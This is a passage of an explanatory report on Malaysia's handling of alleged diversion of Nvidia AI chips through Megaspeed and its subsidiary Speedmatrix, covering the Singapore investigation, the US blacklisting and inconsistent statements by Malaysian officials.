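Malaysia has told companies to comply with the US rule but has not made it part of Malaysian law. On 18 November Johari said that data centres should follow the rule and that it would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule applied to services for third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official details. The next day his deputy, Sim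 Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would itself review whether chips had been re-exported and whether the shipments complied with local law (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

The United States then added seven companies, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. On 24 November MITI said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise data centres not to host, lease space to or serve these companies, as Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. MITI is not reported to have named a Malaysian law that a data centre would break by ignoring this advice.

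Data centres have commercial reasons to follow the advice anyway. A property consultant said that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with the US rules, could struggle to get funding (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The government has an economic interest too, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

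Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the US restrictions "quite worrying" on 6 December but said the situation was under control for now. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he had asked two ministers to assess the effect on the semiconductor industry, and that Malaysia was seeking a common position with other Southeast Asian countries. He had also discussed the problem with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong.

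## What has the investigation found by December 2026?

Malaysia has not announced where the servers in the Singapore fraud case are or whether they left the country. Its only published legal conclusion about them is MITI's March 2025 statement that the Strategic Trade Act did not cover the chips.

In November 2026, Malaysian ministers and MITI disclosed two inquiries. Police had been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, and MITI and customs were checking whether chips imported by the cloud computing company Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had been sent abroad. The prime minister said there was no indication that they had. Most of what officials said that month concerned Megaspeed, which Singapore has investigated but not charged. Even a full account of Megaspeed's chips might not explain what happened to the servers in the fraud case.

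### Why the matter returned in November 2026

Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and installs its own servers there. Megaspeed had already faced scrutiny over the alleged diversion of AI chips to China before press reports in early November linked it to a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November and returned less than two weeks later.

The effect on Malaysian business was immediate. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost RM5.5 billion in market value that week, about an eighth of its value, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Bankers said about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled.

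There are two allegations about Speedmatrix. The first is that it may have helped deliver restricted chips to China. MITI was responding to this claim on 13 November, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The second comes from The New York Times, which, as Tan notes, reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a YTL data centre in the state of Johor on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In that account, as in the 2025 report about the Chinese engineers, the chips stay in Malaysia, so a customs search for re-exports could test the first allegation but not the second.

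Such arrangements may be common. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to 49% Chinese business and asks them for some information about their customers.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It says it complies with all US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

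### Singapore's statement of 12 November

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs disclosed that police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 on suspicion of false declarations over server purchases. The raids and first fraud charges came the same month, but prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

The ministry did not say which of the companies under investigation had bought the servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, so Megaspeed may have bought some, all or none of them. It is also unclear how many of these servers are involved in the fraud charges.

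To find out whether the servers had left Malaysia, police had to compare the companies' declarations with records from the places the servers came from and went to, so Singapore asked the United States and "other destination jurisdictions" for information. Singapore's ministry did not name Malaysia in that sentence, although Malaysia is the only destination it identified.

As early as 7 July 2025, Singapore's police and prosecutors met the US authorities, complained about Supermicro's limited cooperation and asked for help. Repeated requests since then have produced little.

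The statement gives the most detail about Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its main controllers. On 24 June 2025 BIS, the US export control agency, carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with Huang present. This is a check on whether exported goods are with the declared user. The ministry said the check was voluntary and that Singapore had not previously known of American interest in Huang or the company. It did not give the result.

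Singapore police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport. In February 2026, after consulting prosecutors, they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the possible false declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and returned her passport on 26 February. She left that day, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The ministry said police had not investigated her for espionage.

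The decision on Huang did not clear Megaspeed. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Presumably none of the six is among the four defendants Singapore had charged by then. Their absence from Singapore may help explain why this part of the investigation has moved more slowly than the fraud case, though the ministry did not say so.

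### The US blacklisting

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. The rule's wording also covers possible future diversion, so BIS did not need to trace a missing server before acting.

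Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export regulations, which officials will refuse by default. These listing decisions are made by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. The listing is good evidence that Washington takes the suspicion seriously, but much weaker evidence about where particular chips went.

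BIS listed three of the companies under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. MITI replied on 24 November that only the first two belonged there. Malaysia's investment authority had no record of PT Megaspeed International as a Malaysian company, or as an operator or tenant of a data centre in the country. Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

### What Malaysian officials said

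Malaysia at first seemed to be waiting for someone else to act. On 10 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reported.

Two days later Johari said that Malaysia would cooperate with a formal request to investigate Speedmatrix but had not received one. According to Astro Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026), he saw no law that would apply if the company was renting data centre space and had bought the chips for its own use there. He said the government would have to look into the matter if there were restrictions on re-exporting the chips.

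MITI was firmer on 13 November, the day after Singapore's statement. It said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and was working with customs to find out whether their chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether that was legal. It also promised independent checks based on the available evidence, and did not mention waiting for a foreign request. AsiaOne reports that MITI reminded companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. The reminder suggests that someone had been presenting MITI's visits to Speedmatrix's data centres as official approval, although the ministry did not identify anyone.

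Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more reassuring that day. Asked about Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, he replied, "There has not been any indication of that" (The Star, *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case*, 2026). He also said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, but would cooperate.

On 14 November Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail disclosed that police had opened an investigation paper "as early as April 2025" into US allegations about illicit procurement, proxy companies and the use of Malaysia as a transit country, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). MITI leads the investigation, which also involves customs, the communications regulator, the central bank and the tax authority. The last two, which Tengku Zafrul had not named when he described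 the team in March 2025, would be useful for finding out who was behind a proxy company and where its money came from.

Saifuddin called the investigation "very complex" and said police had told MITI about their progress. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that he declined to say whether police had found evidence for the allegations.

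He also said the investigation was under the Strategic Trade Act. This is puzzling because MITI had already ruled out a breach of the Act in the Singapore transaction, and its permit rule came only in July 2025. Perhaps the police were considering the Act's narrower provisions, such as those on weapons-related use, or looking at other shipments. The investigation could also have expanded to later exports once the permit rule was in force. Saifuddin is not reported to have explained the legal basis.

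On 18 November, Johari said Malaysia had no evidence of re-exports in breach of US rules. The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, described a broader review in parliament. MITI's statement of 13 November concerned chips imported by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, but the review Sim described would cover chips "brought into or routed through the country", in Malaysiakini's paraphrase. That could include the servers in the fraud case, whoever imported them. Malaysia is not known to have published any results from the review by early December.

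After the US blacklisting, MITI promised action against anyone "found to have contravened any laws", but it did not say it had found any violators. On 30 November, Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its products. He said Malaysia needed this to enforce its regulations effectively, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). He made the request almost 21 months after MITI began investigating the Singapore servers, which suggests that the government still lacked basic information about who was buying the chips. Anwar's remarks on 6 December were about the economic effects of the US restrictions and included no findings.

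### Had anyone asked Malaysia for help?

Anwar's statement that there had been no formal request seems inconsistent with two other official accounts. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia whether the servers had gone anywhere else. The day after Anwar spoke, Saifuddin said the United States had raised its complaint through MITI, which was responsible for returning the response.

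The best-supported explanation is that Anwar and Johari were talking about different requests. Anwar was answering a question about Megaspeed, while Johari had been asked about a formal request to investigate Speedmatrix. Singapore's question in 2025 was about a group of servers, and the American complaint, as Saifuddin described it, was about diversion through Malaysia in general, so Megaspeed may not have come up in either.

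This fits the American complaint better than it fits Singapore's question. Singapore now describes Megaspeed and the servers as part of the same investigation, so its question about the servers may have been relevant to Megaspeed even if Malaysia did not know that at the time.

Anwar may also have been relying on the word "formal". Police and customs agencies can exchange information informally, but a request for evidence to use in court usually goes through official legal channels. Singapore has said that it asked for information, but not how. Its prosecutors told a court in June 2025 that some foreign agencies had not replied, but the published account omits which agencies these were and what kind of request they had received. This reading is plausible but has little direct support.

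Singapore's request may also have gone to an agency and never reached Prime Minister Anwar, or Anwar may have been wrong. The public statements do not settle this. But Malaysia knew of foreign concerns whether or not it received a formal request, since Tengku Zafrul had publicly discussed Washington's demands in March 2025.

Johari's remark on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation raises a similar problem, because by Saifuddin's account an inquiry led by Johari's own ministry had been open for 19 months. The two statements are compatible if the police were investigating diversion generally and had not singled out Speedmatrix, and Saifuddin is not reported to have named the company as a target. But three days after Johari's remark, MITI was checking chips that Speedmatrix had imported, so the remark was out of date by then and may have been incomplete when he made it.

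### What "no indication" means

Anwar spoke about evidence of export, and MITI was still checking with customs that day whether any chips had left Malaysia. He did not claim that officials had found the chips. To do that, officials would need to identify the machines that Megaspeed or Speedmatrix had imported, preferably by serial number, and then track them down. No Malaysian official has publicly claimed to have done this for Megaspeed's servers or for those in the fraud case.

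The value of "no indication" depends on how likely Malaysia was to notice an export. An export before July 2025 might have left no permit application. Customs declarations could be vague or false. In the two airport seizures of 2026, for example, the shippers allegedly declared servers as components, so a search of the records for "Nvidia servers" would have missed them. The permit rule makes lawful exports easier to trace, but a smuggler is unlikely to apply for a permit.

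A visit to a data centre can provide stronger evidence, depending on what the inspectors check. Suppose customs records show that a company imported 1,000 servers. If inspectors find 1,000 machines and match every serial number, they have shown that those servers were in Malaysia that day. If they only count the machines, they could miss that some had been replaced. If they can match only 900, the remaining 100 might be in another data centre, away for repair or in China.

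Even a perfect match would not show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia after the inspectors left, or who was using the chips over a network. Teoh reports that Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. A match would also not cover servers that someone else imported, so inspectors could find every Speedmatrix server without locating those in the fraud case.

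MITI described its visits as "regular monitoring" that "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared", in a statement quoted in *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026). The ministry is not reported to have said when its officials visited Speedmatrix's data centres, how many servers they saw or whether they checked any serial numbers.
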